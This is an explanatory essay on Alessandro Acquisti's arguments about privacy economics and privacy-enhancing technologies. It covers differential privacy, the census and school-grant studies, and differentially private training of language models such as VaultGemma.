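# Alessandro Acquisti on privacy-enhancing technologies and the usefulness of data

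## Background: the economics of privacy and the technologies in question

Alessandro Acquisti is an economist who studies what people, firms and societies gain and lose when personal information is shared or kept private. According to MIT Sloan's faculty page, *Alessandro Acquisti*, he is the T. Wilson (1953) Professor in Management and a Professor of Information Technology there. He moved to MIT from Carnegie Mellon University in July 2025, as Krass (2025) reports in *Research Group Probes the Challenges of Digital Privacy*, an interview with him. He wrote his doctoral dissertation at Berkeley on the economics of privacy and has worked on the subject for about twenty years, drawing on both conventional and behavioral economics.

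Part of that work concerns tools that let an organization analyze data about people while limiting what anyone can learn about each of them. Whether these tools are worth using depends on how they work and on the value of privacy, which economists were debating before most of the tools existed.

### Privacy as an economic good

The economic debate over privacy started in Chicago in the late 1970s. In *An Economic Theory of Privacy* (1978), Posner, then a law professor at the University of Chicago, declined to define privacy and focused on one aspect of it, the concealment of information. Some people try to hide facts about themselves and others try to find them out, and Posner asked which side the law should favor. He argued that a seller should not be free to hide defects in his goods, and that people also sell themselves, to employers, business partners and future spouses. A worker who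 conceals a serious health problem is therefore in much the same position as a seller who hides a defect. In his view, a legal right to conceal the problem would make dealings between people more costly, "much as if we permitted fraud in the sale of goods".

Posner made an exception for private conversation, which he wanted to protect because people speak more guardedly and communicate less when they think others are listening. He also saw no need for the US Census Bureau to pay households for their answers, partly because the government took precautions against sharing them with creditors and tax collectors. This reasoning is odd in an argument against privacy, because it relies on the government protecting the data after households disclose it.

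The Chicago economist George Stigler reached a similar view in 1980. People like to publicize what is good about them and hide what is bad, so a borrower's refusal to show a credit history suggests to the lender that it is bad. According to *The Economics of Privacy*, a survey of the field by Acquisti, Taylor and Wagman, Stigler thought that a law blocking such information would leave the bad risks in place, shift their cost to other people, and send money and labor to less productive uses.

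Jack Hirshleifer, another economist, disagreed on two grounds. First, he thought privacy was more than a restriction on collecting data; it had to do with autonomy within society. In a metaphor that Acquisti (2024) recalls in *The Economics of Privacy at a Crossroads*, Hirshleifer wondered whether the Chicago pioneers, who believed they had discovered a continent, had landed on a peninsula and mistaken it for the mainland. Second, he argued that gathering information can be inefficient, because information can be worth more to the person who obtains it than to society as a whole. Where people only trade existing goods, it may do nothing except move wealth from the ignorant to the informed, and then the effort of obtaining it is wasted.

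Acquisti and colleagues give an example in which secrecy is better than disclosure. Suppose a business student's ability is a number θ between 0 and 1, known only to her and equal to what she will later produce at work. Earning a grade of g takes effort worth g/θ, so abler students need less effort for the same grade. If the school publishes grades, students study to stand out. A student of ability θ earns a grade of θ²/2, and employers infer her ability from it and pay her θ, which leaves her with θ/2 after subtracting her effort. If the school keeps grades secret, nobody spends effort on them and employers pay everyone a wage equal to the average ability. Even the ablest student keeps only 1/2 when grades are public, so if average ability is 1/2 or more, secrecy leaves no student worse off. Nine of the fifteen most selective American MBA programs withheld grades from employers.

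The example shows that concealment need not make a market less efficient. But it leaves out any benefit from matching able people to the jobs that suit them, which was a large part of Posner and Stigler's concern.

In the mid-1990s, as the web spread, Hal Varian added a distinction that the Chicago writers had missed. A shopper may want a merchant to know her tastes, so that she gets offers she likes, but not the most she would pay, because the merchant could then charge her that much. Neither fact is discreditable. Varian also worried that a shopper who shares data with one firm for good reasons may have little idea who buys it next or what they do with it.

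Acquisti and colleagues imagine a monopolist with no production costs, whose customers' valuations of the product, meaning the most each would pay, are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Knowing only this spread, the monopolist charges 1/2, earns a profit of 1/4 and leaves customers with gains worth 1/8. Now suppose each customer can sell proof of her own valuation. A customer who values the product at exactly the posted price gains nothing from buying it, so she will sell her proof for almost nothing. The lowest valuation among those still holding out is then slightly higher, so the monopolist raises the posted price to match it, and the next customer is in the same position. Eventually every customer reveals her valuation for no payment, and the monopolist charges each one exactly that amount. Total gains rise from 3/8 to 1/2, so the market is more efficient, but customers receive none of those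 gains, even though they owned their data from the start.

Acquisti regards the dispute between Posner and Hirshleifer as still open, and it affects how privacy-enhancing technologies should be judged. If privacy is concealment, a tool that keeps data from an analyst harms the market, and the only question is by how much. But if people want to share some information and withhold the rest, a tool that lets them do so could leave everyone better off. Acquisti's argument that privacy and data analysis are compatible depends on such tools existing.

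### What the tools hide, and from whom

Privacy-enhancing technologies, or PETs, are methods or tools for protecting people's privacy, from anonymous browsing to encryption. Many of them simply keep data away from other people. Acquisti uses the term privacy-preserving analytics, or PPAs, for the narrower class that protects individual data but still permits some analysis of it. He gave Krass differential privacy, homomorphic encryption and federated learning as examples, and said he was interested in how much they degrade the analysis.

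The simplest idea is k-anonymity. Before releasing a table, the data holder blurs or deletes details until each person's record looks the same as at least k − 1 others on the attributes that could identify someone, such as age, sex and postcode. With k set to 5, a woman of 34 might become one of five women in their thirties in the same district. Readers of the table then can't tell which record is hers, though the data holder still can. But if all five women have the same diagnosis, a reader learns hers without knowing which row she is in.

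Federated learning trains a shared model across many devices. Each device computes an adjustment to the model from its own data and sends only that adjustment, not the raw data, to the company that runs the server. Google uses the method for its Gboard keyboard.

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate on encrypted data and return an encrypted answer that only the holder of the key can read. It hides the data from the machine doing the work, such as a rented server.

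Multiparty computation lets several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their data. Suppose three hospitals want to know their total number of cases of a disease. Each splits its number into three random pieces that add up to it, keeps one and gives one to each of the others. Each hospital then adds up the pieces it holds and announces the sum. The three sums add up to the total, and no hospital has seen another's number.

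The last three methods hide the data that go into a calculation, but by themselves they do not limit what the result reveals. If a firm computes its total payroll before and after one employee leaves, anyone who sees both totals can work out that employee's salary, however good the encryption. Differential privacy is designed to address this problem.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that limits how much any one person's data can change the output of an analysis. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2016), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, the journal version of a paper from 2006, define it as follows. Take any two datasets x and x′ that are the same except that one of them contains one additional person. A randomized procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

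Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ S].

The condition must also hold with x and x′ swapped, so the two probabilities differ by a factor of at most e^ε in either direction. Someone has to choose ε (epsilon), the privacy-loss parameter. The factor is about 1.11 at an epsilon of 0.1 and 2.7 at 1. At 5 it is 148, which is a weak privacy guarantee.

The factor also applies to the probability of anything that later happens because of the output. Ghosh and Roth (2011), in *Selling Privacy at Auction*, give the example of a person whom an insurer might refuse health cover. If her chance of refusal would be 2% without her data in the analysis, it is at most about 2.2% with her data included, at an epsilon of 0.1.

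The guarantee covers only what a person's own record adds to the result, which is narrower than it may sound. Suppose people know that Alice smokes, and a differentially private study finds that smoking is linked to lung disease. They will now think Alice is at high risk. But they would have thought so whether or not she took part, so, as Dwork and colleagues explain, the definition does not count this as a loss of her privacy.

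The oldest way of meeting the definition comes from surveys on embarrassing subjects. Each respondent tells the truth with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1) and otherwise gives the opposite answer. At an epsilon of 0.1, respondents tell the truth 52.5% of the time, so a single answer reveals very little, even to the person collecting it. The analyst knows the rate of false answers and can correct the total for it, but the random errors in individual answers still add up. Suppose a retailer has 100,000 customers, of whom 3,000 bought a certain product, and uses this method to ask each customer whether they bought it. Its estimate of the number of buyers will have a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of about 3,160, more than the number itself.

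If the customers trust the retailer with their purchase records, it can publish a far more accurate count. It counts the buyers exactly and adds random noise once, before anyone outside sees the figure. Adding or removing one person changes a count by at most 1, so noise from a Laplace distribution of scale 1/ε is enough. This distribution has a sharp peak at zero and falls away evenly on both sides, with the probability of a noise value y proportional to e^(−ε|y|). If the true count is 3,000 with Alice's record and 2,999 without it, the distances from any published figure to those two counts differ by at most 1. The probabilities of publishing that figure in the two cases therefore differ by a factor of at most e^ε, as the definition requires.

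The standard deviation of this noise is √2/ε, or about 14 when epsilon is 0.1, however many people are in the data. If the true count is 3,000 buyers, that is an error of about 0.5%, and the published figure will fall between 2,970 and 3,030 about 95% of the time. If the retailer instead asks how many people bought the product in one small town, and the true answer is 20, the standard deviation is still 14, or about 70% of the count. Roughly one time in fifteen, the published number of buyers would be below zero. *Counting Queries*, a post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains that the method works extremely well for large groups and gets worse as groups shrink. The authors regard this as correct behavior, since a question about a group of one ought to get a useless answer.

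Publishing the whole table of towns would not solve this problem for a retailer. Suppose there are 150 towns with 20 buyers each. Each buyer lives in only one town, so the table as a whole still satisfies an epsilon of 0.1 with the same noise in every cell. But each cell is nearly worthless on its own, and the sum of all 150 has a standard deviation of about 173, or 6% of the national total. Adding the same noise once to a direct national count would give a standard deviation of only about 0.5%.

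Asking more questions about the same people also makes each answer less accurate for a given total epsilon, because the epsilons add up. If the retailer wants answers to ten overlapping questions and a total epsilon of 0.1, it can give each question an epsilon of 0.01. The noise in each answer then has a standard deviation of about 141, which is 5% of 3,000 and seven times the count of 20. How useful the protected data is therefore depends on how fine-grained the question is. With the same records and the same guarantee, a single national figure loses almost no accuracy, but weekly figures for every small town may be too noisy to be much use.

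## Acquisti's case that privacy and data analysis can go together

Acquisti made this argument most boldly in *What will a future without secrets look like?*, a 2013 talk at the TEDGlobal conference. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, he told the audience that over twenty years researchers had built tools to make almost any electronic transaction more private. His examples were Tor, which lets people browse the web anonymously, Pretty Good Privacy, which encrypts email, and privacy-preserving data mining. He concluded that "we can have the benefits of big data while protecting privacy".

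Tor and Pretty Good Privacy are poor evidence that a firm can protect data and still learn from it, because they keep data away from outsiders, who can't analyze what they never receive. Only the data mining is relevant to that claim. Acquisti also said that these tools shift costs and revenues between the holders of data and the people the data is about, which was probably why the public did not hear more about them. The IAPP's writer replied that people were hearing about them, citing a recent *Financial Times* report of fast-rising profits in the industry.

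Acquisti was more careful in his 2016 survey with Taylor and Wagman. They thought that PETs could protect sensitive data without cutting off the consumer information that businesses value. But the tools make that information less detailed, and so less valuable. For example, an advertiser might still learn that 40,000 of a site's readers play golf, but not which ones. They left for future research how large this loss is compared with the gain in privacy, and whether it falls on the people in the data or on the firms holding it.

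### Who pays for protection

When Raphael Bostic, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, interviewed him for the Atlanta Fed's *Speaking Publicly on Privacy* (2019), Acquisti still could not say who would be worse off if people started using cryptographic tools that left Google with less data. Consumers might see advertising that matched their interests less well. Society might suffer because researchers studying cancer or an epidemic would have worse data. Or Google might just earn less. He said all three could be true at once, "but we have no idea".

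The losses that privacy can cause differ in kind. If Google earns less because its customers or advertisers keep more, the money has only changed hands, whereas a missed medical finding is a loss to everyone. A firm estimating its own losses from privacy will not separate the two.

In a lecture at the Technion in Israel in September 2020, Acquisti recalled the economist Eli Noam's argument from the 1990s that encryption mostly determines who pays whom. Suppose a shopper's data are worth $10 to a retailer, and keeping them secret is worth $4 to her. If the two can bargain at no cost, the retailer gets the data whether or not she can encrypt them, but if she can, it must pay her between $4 and $10. If secrecy is worth $15 to her, the data stay secret either way, but without encryption she must pay the retailer at least $10 not to collect them.

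Shoppers don't negotiate with retailers over their browsing records, and most don't know what retailers have collected. Whoever controls the data at the start will usually keep control, so encryption affects what happens to the data as well as who pays. Still, Noam's argument explains why Acquisti keeps saying that both privacy and the lack of it redistribute wealth.

The same lecture has a weaker version of the claim from 2013. According to one slide, PETs "*may* allow us to have the cake and eat it too" (Acquisti's emphasis).

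In 2023 Acquisti and Ryan Steed, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon, criticized the research for leaving this uncertainty unresolved. They accepted that privacy-preserving analytics offer a compromise in theory, but thought the practical effects were largely untested. Computer scientists mostly study how epsilon relates to some measure of statistical error, while the people affected care about other things. A politician worries that noise in the census will redraw an electoral map, and an advertiser worries about sales. Critics of the US Census Bureau said that its use of differential privacy would damage the data, while privacy advocates objected that one of Google's replacements for tracking cookies protected people too little.

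Acquisti and Steed called for social scientists to measure these downstream, practical effects on people and organizations. They accepted that ordinary legal protections would suit some uses of data better, and that a PPA can entrench a harmful practice. But a PPA might also let a platform share sensitive data with outside auditors looking for discrimination, which the platform could otherwise refuse to do on privacy grounds.

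### The scale

Acquisti developed his position most fully in "The Economics of Privacy at a Crossroads," a chapter drafted in January 2024 and published that August in a University of Chicago Press volume. He thinks economists have taught the public to picture privacy policy as a scale, with the economic benefits of data, such as free services, innovation and efficiency, on one side and the benefits of privacy, such as freedom and autonomy, on the other. One side can rise only if the other falls, so a privacy law or a PET gives up something tangible for something abstract. Acquisti disputes both what the scale puts on each side and the assumption that one must fall for the other to rise, and he says his objections are economic, not moral.

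Acquisti objects to how data's benefits are weighed, because nobody knows how large they are for each group or who receives them. His example is behavioral advertising, which selects ads for people based on records of their past activity. In 2011 an advertising executive called it "a rare win for everyone". There is a respectable economic argument for this claim, since consumers and merchants have trouble finding each other, and intermediaries such as Google and Meta use data to match them.

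Acquisti describes the same market differently. A merchant selling golf equipment used to buy ad space in publications that golfers read. Now an intermediary can recognize a golfer while she watches a TikTok video, or on a cheap website after she has left an expensive newspaper, so the newspaper has lost much of its power to sell her attention. The merchant is no better off, because it now bids for her attention against sellers of Italian shoes and Mexican vacations. Publishers and merchants both face more competition, and the few large intermediaries can keep much of the gain.

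Both stories could be true, and existing research doesn't show how the gains are divided. Studies of publishers find that targeted ads bring in more money per ad, but the estimated increase ranges from about 4% in a study by Acquisti, Marotta and Abhishek to 18% in an independent study and over 50% in one by Google. These studies start with visitors who have already reached the publisher's site, so they miss anything the publisher lost because targeting lets advertisers reach the same people on many other sites and apps. Merchants may be paying for targeting mainly to stop rivals from poaching their customers. Researchers have studied consumers least, and the intermediaries, who could measure most of this, have little reason to pay for research that might embarrass them.

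This is a good reason to distrust the claim that everyone wins, but a weaker reason to think that protecting data would sacrifice little value. If the intermediaries keep most of the value, a tool that destroyed it would still cause a loss, even if few consumers noticed.

Acquisti thinks the benefits of privacy look small because economists have measured so few of them. Harms from lost privacy are common, but they vary so much in kind, size and likelihood that nobody can add them up. He calls this the aggregation problem. Suppose that tracking exposes a person to twenty separate harms, each with a 0.5% chance of happening in a given year and an average cost of $1,000. Avoiding any one of them is worth only $5 a year, too little to justify a regulator's attention, but avoiding all twenty is worth $100 a year for every person tracked.

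Some of the real harms are tiny and constant. In tests by Borgolte and Feamster that Acquisti cites, blocking trackers cut the median loading time of a web page by up to 244 milliseconds. At that maximum, someone who opens 100 pages a day would save about two and a half hours a year. Other harms are rare and severe. In 2017 prosecutors in Mississippi charged a woman with second-degree murder after a failed pregnancy, relying heavily on her search history. She spent time in jail before the case was dismissed. Her case can still count as a privacy harm, but according to local reporting, the police got the searches from her own phone and not from Google, so privacy-preserving analytics on Google's servers would not have helped her.

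This argument also has a gap, since an effect that economists have not measured is not necessarily large. Acquisti accepts that data can have unforeseen good effects on third parties as well as bad ones. His point is about what regulators should do in the meantime, because they will never act if they must first prove a net harm that nobody can calculate. He also leaves open whether anyone should try to put a price on all these effects, as a society may reasonably treat privacy as a right and accept some loss of business to protect it.

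### The beam

The beam matters most for whether privacy and analysis are compatible. Some of Acquisti's arguments against it are much better than others.

Acquisti points out that US lawmakers have passed many privacy laws since the 1980s, and that these did not stop the rise of a data economy worth an estimated trillion dollars. This proves little, because nobody knows how large the industry would have become without the laws. He adds that the laws failed to calm consumers' worries. If they protected people only weakly, it's no surprise that they did little to hold back the industry.

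He is more convincing on the studies that do find costs. Many find small effects, and many cover only a few months or years, including the period when firms are still paying to adapt. Researchers tend to measure something that matters to business, such as the effectiveness of ads, and then assume that consumers lose as well. Most of the studies also examine a rule that covers only some people. When Apple began requiring apps to ask iPhone users for permission to track them in 2021, advertisers could move their budgets to people they could still track. A study of that change will pick up this shift in spending, but it can't show whether the cost would be smaller or larger if the rule covered everyone and the money had nowhere else to go.

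Acquisti's best argument that privacy and data analysis can go together is that protection can increase the amount of data available, because people who expect others to misuse their data may refuse to provide it. He discusses a study of electronic records that help clinics trace patients who have dropped out of HIV care. The study treated patients' refusal to be traced as a drawback of privacy. Acquisti thinks these patients have too little privacy, and that more of them would agree to be traced if they trusted the clinic to use their data only for treatment. That is a conjecture, but Miller and Tucker found something similar for genetic tests in the United States. State laws that gave people control over who else saw their results encouraged testing, while laws that relied on notifying people discouraged it. So protection can increase or reduce the supply of data, depending on its design.

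Acquisti brings in privacy-preserving analytics, which he says economists have mostly ignored, only after all this. His main evidence is a study he did with Steed and others, in which the errors that differential privacy added to school funding were small compared with errors already in the data. But he writes that there is "no free lunch", because less detailed data can be worth less. He also says the techniques protect privacy only "to some degree" and are "no panacea", since a firm can hide people's identities and still target them in ways that harm them.

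### Who has to prove what

Acquisti says that privacy protection is usually presumed to be costly, and that anyone who wants regulation must first show a quantifiable harm. He would reverse this burden of proof. He asks what evidence there is that firms could not provide their current products and services in more private ways, or that new, more private systems could not efficiently replace the old ones.

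The main change since 2016 is in how Acquisti treats the unknown cost of PETs. In the survey with Taylor and Wagman, the cost was something researchers did not yet know. By 2024 he was using the same gap in knowledge to argue against people who assume the cost is high. Apart from the school-funding study, he had little new evidence about the techniques themselves, so he had mostly shifted the burden of proof. He had not simply grown more confident over the years, since he made his most confident claim in 2013.

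Putting the burden on firms makes practical sense because they can run the test. Google can add noise to part of its advertising system and measure the effect on revenue, which an outside economist can't do. But taken literally, the demand is impossible to meet, because no firm can show that no technique, known or unknown, would ever work. It would be fairer to ask firms to try the well-understood techniques and publish the results.

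Even then, someone has to decide what counts as replacing a system "efficiently". Suppose a retailer tries a private version of its recommendation system and loses 3% of its sales. Whether that is too much depends on what the extra privacy is worth, which Acquisti says nobody can measure. Reversing the burden of proof therefore still leaves someone to weigh privacy against lost sales. The burden of proof determines who loses when nobody can make that comparison, and at present that is usually the consumer.

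A single working example refutes the claim that privacy and analysis always conflict, but it doesn't show that the conflict is small in any other case. The retailer in the earlier example could publish an accurate national count of buyers, while the same privacy guarantee made the count for a small town nearly useless.

Whether privacy and data analysis can go together depends largely on whether the data is used to learn about a group or to act on one person. A hospital testing whether a drug works doesn't need to know which patient is which, so it loses little from a technique that hides individuals. Varian's merchant, who wants to know the most a particular shopper will pay, needs information about that shopper. If the merchant had to set the shopper's price with a differentially private procedure at an epsilon of 0.1, any given price would be at most 1.11 times as likely with her record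 in the data as without it. Her record would hardly affect what she paid, which would protect her well but defeat the merchant's purpose. Better mathematics won't resolve this conflict, because the shopper's gain is the merchant's loss. Acquisti more or less accepts this when he writes that some trade-offs between the two sides are unavoidable, "aside, perhaps and sometimes, from privacy-enhancing technologies".

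In *The Drive for Privacy and the Difficulty of Achieving It*, Acquisti, Brandimarte and Loewenstein (2021) doubted that many consumers would choose to use privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs). Many have never heard of PETs, distrust them or find them too much trouble. Those who do protect themselves often misjudge how well it works. In a survey by the search company DuckDuckGo, two-thirds of people who had used private browsing overestimated its protection. Firms also adapt. When people started managing their cookies, the small files that let sites recognize a browser, advertisers moved to tracking that was harder to block. Acquisti and his coauthors concluded that PETs were unlikely to work as intended without comprehensive regulation that set a baseline of protection for everyone.

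They were writing mainly about tools that people use for themselves. With most privacy-preserving analytics, consumers don't have that option, because the retailer decides whether to add noise to its sales figures. This raises an awkward question for Acquisti. If firms lose so little by using these techniques, why would anyone have to make them do it? One answer is that the retailer bears the whole loss of accuracy, while the benefit goes to customers, who can't see the noise and so can't reward the retailer for adding it. In that situation, even a very small loss is enough to deter a firm.

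## How much value is lost when data are protected

Protecting data usually means removing detail, and less detailed data can answer fewer questions. If a hospital publishes patients' ages only in ten-year bands, researchers can't use its tables to find out whether a side effect begins at 62 or at 68. A retailer that declines to add noise to its figures may be avoiding only a tiny loss of value, or it may have good reason to think the loss would be large.

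Economists have also measured losses from privacy rules, the most serious of them in medicine. Miller and Tucker (2009), in *Privacy Protection and Technology Diffusion*, found that state laws restricting what hospitals could disclose about patients cut hospitals' adoption of electronic medical records by more than 24%. Electronic records are worth more to a hospital if it can exchange them with other hospitals, and the laws made that harder. In 2011 they estimated that a 10% increase in births at hospitals with electronic records meant 16 fewer newborn deaths per 100,000 births, so if both estimates are right, the privacy laws increased newborn deaths.

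*The Impact of Privacy Regulation and Technology Incentives* (Adjerid, Acquisti and colleagues, 2016) found a more mixed result for health information exchanges, the networks through which hospitals and doctors share records. Privacy rules alone were associated with fewer exchanges. But among the states that offered incentives to set up exchanges, only those that also required patients' consent saw a net increase in working exchanges. The consent rules may have reassured patients, or the states that passed both kinds of law may have been better prepared to begin with.

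Both findings concern laws rather than privacy-enhancing technologies. A law that stops one hospital from sending a record to another withholds all the information in it, whereas a privacy-preserving technique is supposed to leave some of it usable. These studies are therefore good evidence that restricting data can lose a lot of value, but weak evidence of how much value is lost when noise is added.

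Acquisti offers two explanations for why published studies mostly find costs. The costs may be real, or economists may pick questions they can answer quickly with available data, such as what happened to venture capital investment after a new law, while the benefits take years to appear and are hard to trace to the law. He also thinks economists slant the presentation of their results. For example, Buckman, Adjerid and Tucker found that privacy protection can increase demand for COVID-19 vaccines, but they titled their paper "Privacy Regulation and Barriers to Public Health".

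### School grants

The best evidence on noise itself comes from Steed, Acquisti and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Impacts of Statistical Uncertainty and Privacy*. They studied how much less accurate differential privacy would make the division of Title I grants, the federal money for US school districts with many poor children. These grants came to more than $16 billion in 2019. A formula divides the money according to the Census Bureau's estimates of the number of poor children in each district, which already contain errors.

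They treated the official estimates as the truth and drew 1,000 alternative sets, moving each district's figure at random by amounts roughly in line with the Bureau's own error margins. When they ran the formula on each set, the districts that lost money lost an average total of $1.058 billion. Adding differentially private noise at an epsilon of 0.1 raised the loss to $1.109 billion, an increase of $51 million, or about 5%. Each total has a standard error of about $31 million, so the $51 million is imprecise, but it is clearly small compared with the loss without the noise.

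An epsilon of 0.1 is strict. For the data on people in its 2020 redistricting files, the Bureau chose an epsilon of 17.14. But that value covered a large set of tables, while the simulation protected one number per district in one year. Ten years of grants at 0.1 a year would add up to an epsilon of 1.

The noise adds so little error because independent errors don't simply add up. Suppose a district has 1,000 poor children and the official estimate has a standard deviation of 200. Laplace noise at an epsilon of 0.1 has a standard deviation of about 14. Together they have a standard deviation of √(200² + 14²), or about 200.5. But in a district with 30 poor children, where the estimate has a standard deviation of 10, the same noise raises the total to about 17.

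Cui, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Technical Comment on "Policy impacts of statistical uncertainty and privacy"*, objected to treating the official estimates as the truth. A district with an unusually high estimate probably has fewer poor children than the estimate suggests, so they preferred to pull the estimates toward a common baseline before simulating. One way of doing this gave almost the same result as before. Another gave a loss of $2.385 billion from existing errors, with noise adding only 1.84%. Steed, Acquisti and colleagues (2023), in *Response to comment on Policy impacts of statistical uncertainty and privacy*, called the proposal a valuable improvement. It also supports their argument, since it raises the estimated loss from existing errors and barely changes the cost of the noise.

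Steed and his coauthors also tried changing the grant program. Their replication code, Steed's *Impacts of Uncertainty & Differential Privacy on Title I*, varies the total budget, the thresholds at which a district qualifies, and the minimums guaranteed to districts and states. It also replaces single-year estimates with multi-year averages. The existing errors hurt marginalized groups in particular, and the researchers found that reforms could reduce the unequal effects of both these errors and the noise. They recommended multi-year averages, which make the grants more stable. If the errors in each year are independent, averaging five years cuts them by more than half, but a district would wait longer for extra money after a local factory closed.

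This is a good argument for fixing the formula, but the noise still makes the grants slightly less accurate, since Congress could adopt the averages without it. Existing errors also don't justify adding new ones. The study does show that people who worry about misdirected school money should worry much more about the survey estimates than about the noise.

### The census dispute

The Census Bureau first applied differential privacy to a full census in 2020, after its scientists concluded that outsiders could re-identify more than 52 million people by combining published tables with commercial data. Critics worried about more than school grants. States went to court over the effect on redistricting, and demographers and civil rights groups feared that the added noise would distort the figures for small places and minorities.

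Some evidence supports these fears. In *Child poverty by local school district and allocation of federal Title 1 funding*, Sojourner and Van Riper estimated the number of poor children in each school district from differentially private census files and from the ordinary ones. The two estimates differed by 8.6% on average. *Impacts of Differential Privacy on Fostering more Racially and Ethnically Diverse Elementary Schools* (2023) examines a use that depends on data for smaller areas, redrawing school attendance boundaries to reduce segregation. In simulations for 67 Georgia districts, stronger privacy made the new boundaries less effective at reducing segregation.

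In Nextgov's *Statistical Uncertainty Could be Problematic for Evidence-Based Policies, Study Finds* (2022), Acquisti said that criticisms of differential privacy were fair, and he warned against over-generalizing from the school-grant result. He wanted researchers to study the effects "context by context, scenario by scenario". In his 2023 article with Steed, he argued that weaker privacy could also damage the data, because people who don't trust the census may not answer it. That would most harm the figures for groups that are already hard to count.

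The critics won on June 4, 2026, when the US Commerce Department, which oversees the Census Bureau, banned every method that adds random noise to published statistics. The order, *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), directs the Bureau to make figures coarser instead, by rounding or grouping them, and to withhold figures only as a last resort. The ban also covers record swapping, an older method that the Bureau began using for census publications in 1990. According to the Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), the order does not affect data the Bureau has already published, including the 2020 census. The Bureau plans to release a trial product for the 2030 census in mid-2027.

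Dwork (2026), in *An American privacy emergency*, wrote that the Bureau had planned to use differential privacy again in 2030. Dwork helped invent the technique, so she is hardly neutral, but her main objection to the order is easy to check. Suppose a county has two towns, North Bend and South Bend, each with one brewery and one bottling company, and the agency publishes employee totals only for pairs of firms. The two South Bend firms have 38 employees, the two breweries have 48, and the two publicly owned firms, the North Bend brewery and the South Bend bottler, have 50. Adding the last two totals, subtracting the first and halving the result gives 30, the exact number of employees at the North Bend brewery, so grouping the firms has not protected their figures.

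The agency can avoid this by publishing fewer totals, and it is doing roughly that. Bureau officials admitted at a conference in August that they would have to stop publishing some datasets, according to attendees' notes that Talking Points Memo obtained for *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026). One official said small groups had always been the hardest to protect and were also hurt most by the protection. The Bureau has also indefinitely delayed the 2025 figures from the American Community Survey, its large yearly survey of households. The Census Project (2026), a coalition of organizations that use census data, called the delay a direct result of the order.

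US law makes it a crime for the Census Bureau to publish data that identify a person, so the Bureau could never have published exact figures for every small group. Noisy counts should therefore be compared with what the Bureau could legally publish instead. A noisy count of a small minority in a rural county is a poor statistic, but it may be better than a count that combines the group with its neighbors, or no count at all.

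A funding formula is a favorable case for adding noise, so the result may not apply to firms. The formula uses one number per district each year, and that number already has a large error. A retailer knows exactly what each customer bought, so any noise it added would be the main error in its data. It also needs far more detailed answers, and needs them every week. Advertisers, by contrast, already buy a lot of guesswork. Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield (2019) found that profiles sold by data brokers were often wrong even about a person's sex. A little more error might matter less to advertisers than they expect, but someone would have to measure its effect.

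### Training models privately

Many firms want consumer data to train models rather than to publish counts. In ordinary training, a computer runs the model on a batch of examples. For each example, it calculates a gradient, a list of numbers showing how to adjust the model's parameters to reduce its error on that example. It then averages the gradients, adjusts the model slightly and moves on to the next batch. An example with a very large gradient, such as a page containing an unusual name and phone number, can have a lasting effect on the model.

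The usual private method, differentially private stochastic gradient descent, first limits each example's influence. If the length of an example's gradient g is more than a fixed limit C, the computer shrinks it to length C. It then adds up the gradients, adds random noise in proportion to C, and divides by the number of examples in the batch, B. With a noise multiplier σ, the adjustment is based on

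(1/B) × [Σ g × min(1, C/‖g‖) + noise with standard deviation σC].

Each step weakens the privacy guarantee, so an accounting program tracks the total epsilon over all of training. Because each batch is a random sample, any one example is absent from most steps, and the calculation takes this into account.

For a given σ, the amount of noise is the same however many examples are in the batch, so a larger batch dilutes it. The retailer's national count was more accurate than its count for a small town for the same reason. Private training therefore uses large batches, which require a lot of computing.

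In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) used this method at Google to train a language model with one billion parameters from scratch, with about 518,000 text sequences per batch, 100,000 steps and a total epsilon of at most 2. They compared it with Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary Google model of similar size, and with GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

| Test (score in %) | VaultGemma, private | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
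|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| SIQA (everyday social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | – |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

VaultGemma, the private model, lost very little on social situations but almost three-quarters of its score on general knowledge. That makes sense, since many training examples show how people behave, while a piece of trivia may appear in only a few. But VaultGemma also used Gemma 2's training data and older recipe, so some of the gap may come from improvements Google made for Gemma 3 rather than from privacy.

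In return, Sinha and colleagues found no memorized text in the protected model. They gave it the first 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) of about a million training passages and checked whether it continued with the next 50. Every ordinary Gemma model they tested did so for some passages. The formal guarantee, however, covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens, not one person. For someone whose details appear in ten sequences, the guarantee weakens to about 20, which offers very little protection.

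In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (September 2026), Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues tested how differential privacy affects the factual accuracy of a model's writing. They asked models to write encyclopedia articles and checked each claim against Wikipedia. On AI topics, 43.2% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 51.9% of Gemma 3 1B's. On science topics, the figures were 39.5% and 50.4%.

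They also tested a cheaper approach, in which a developer takes an ordinary model and uses private training only for the new, sensitive data. They started with GPT-J, an older model with six billion parameters, and trained it further on Wikipedia articles written after its original training. On AI topics, 32.9% of the model's claims were correct before this further training. The share rose to 37.7% with non-private training, but only to 33.8% with private training at an epsilon of 16, and it fell to 31.6% at an epsilon of 8. Private training therefore kept less than a fifth of the improvement at 16, which is already a weak guarantee, and none of it at 8. These differences are small, and the one between non-private training and an epsilon of 16 was not statistically significant. On science topics, where the model was already more accurate, private training kept over a third of the improvement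 at both settings.

When a private model failed to learn a rare fact, it made up a wrong one rather than leaving the fact out. Ramesh and colleagues think this is because noise makes the model less sure of the next word, so wrong words become more likely. They also found that private models often did better on perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, while getting more facts wrong. A developer who checked only perplexity would have missed these errors. Acquisti and Steed had already complained in 2023 that researchers measure abstract error when users care about something else.

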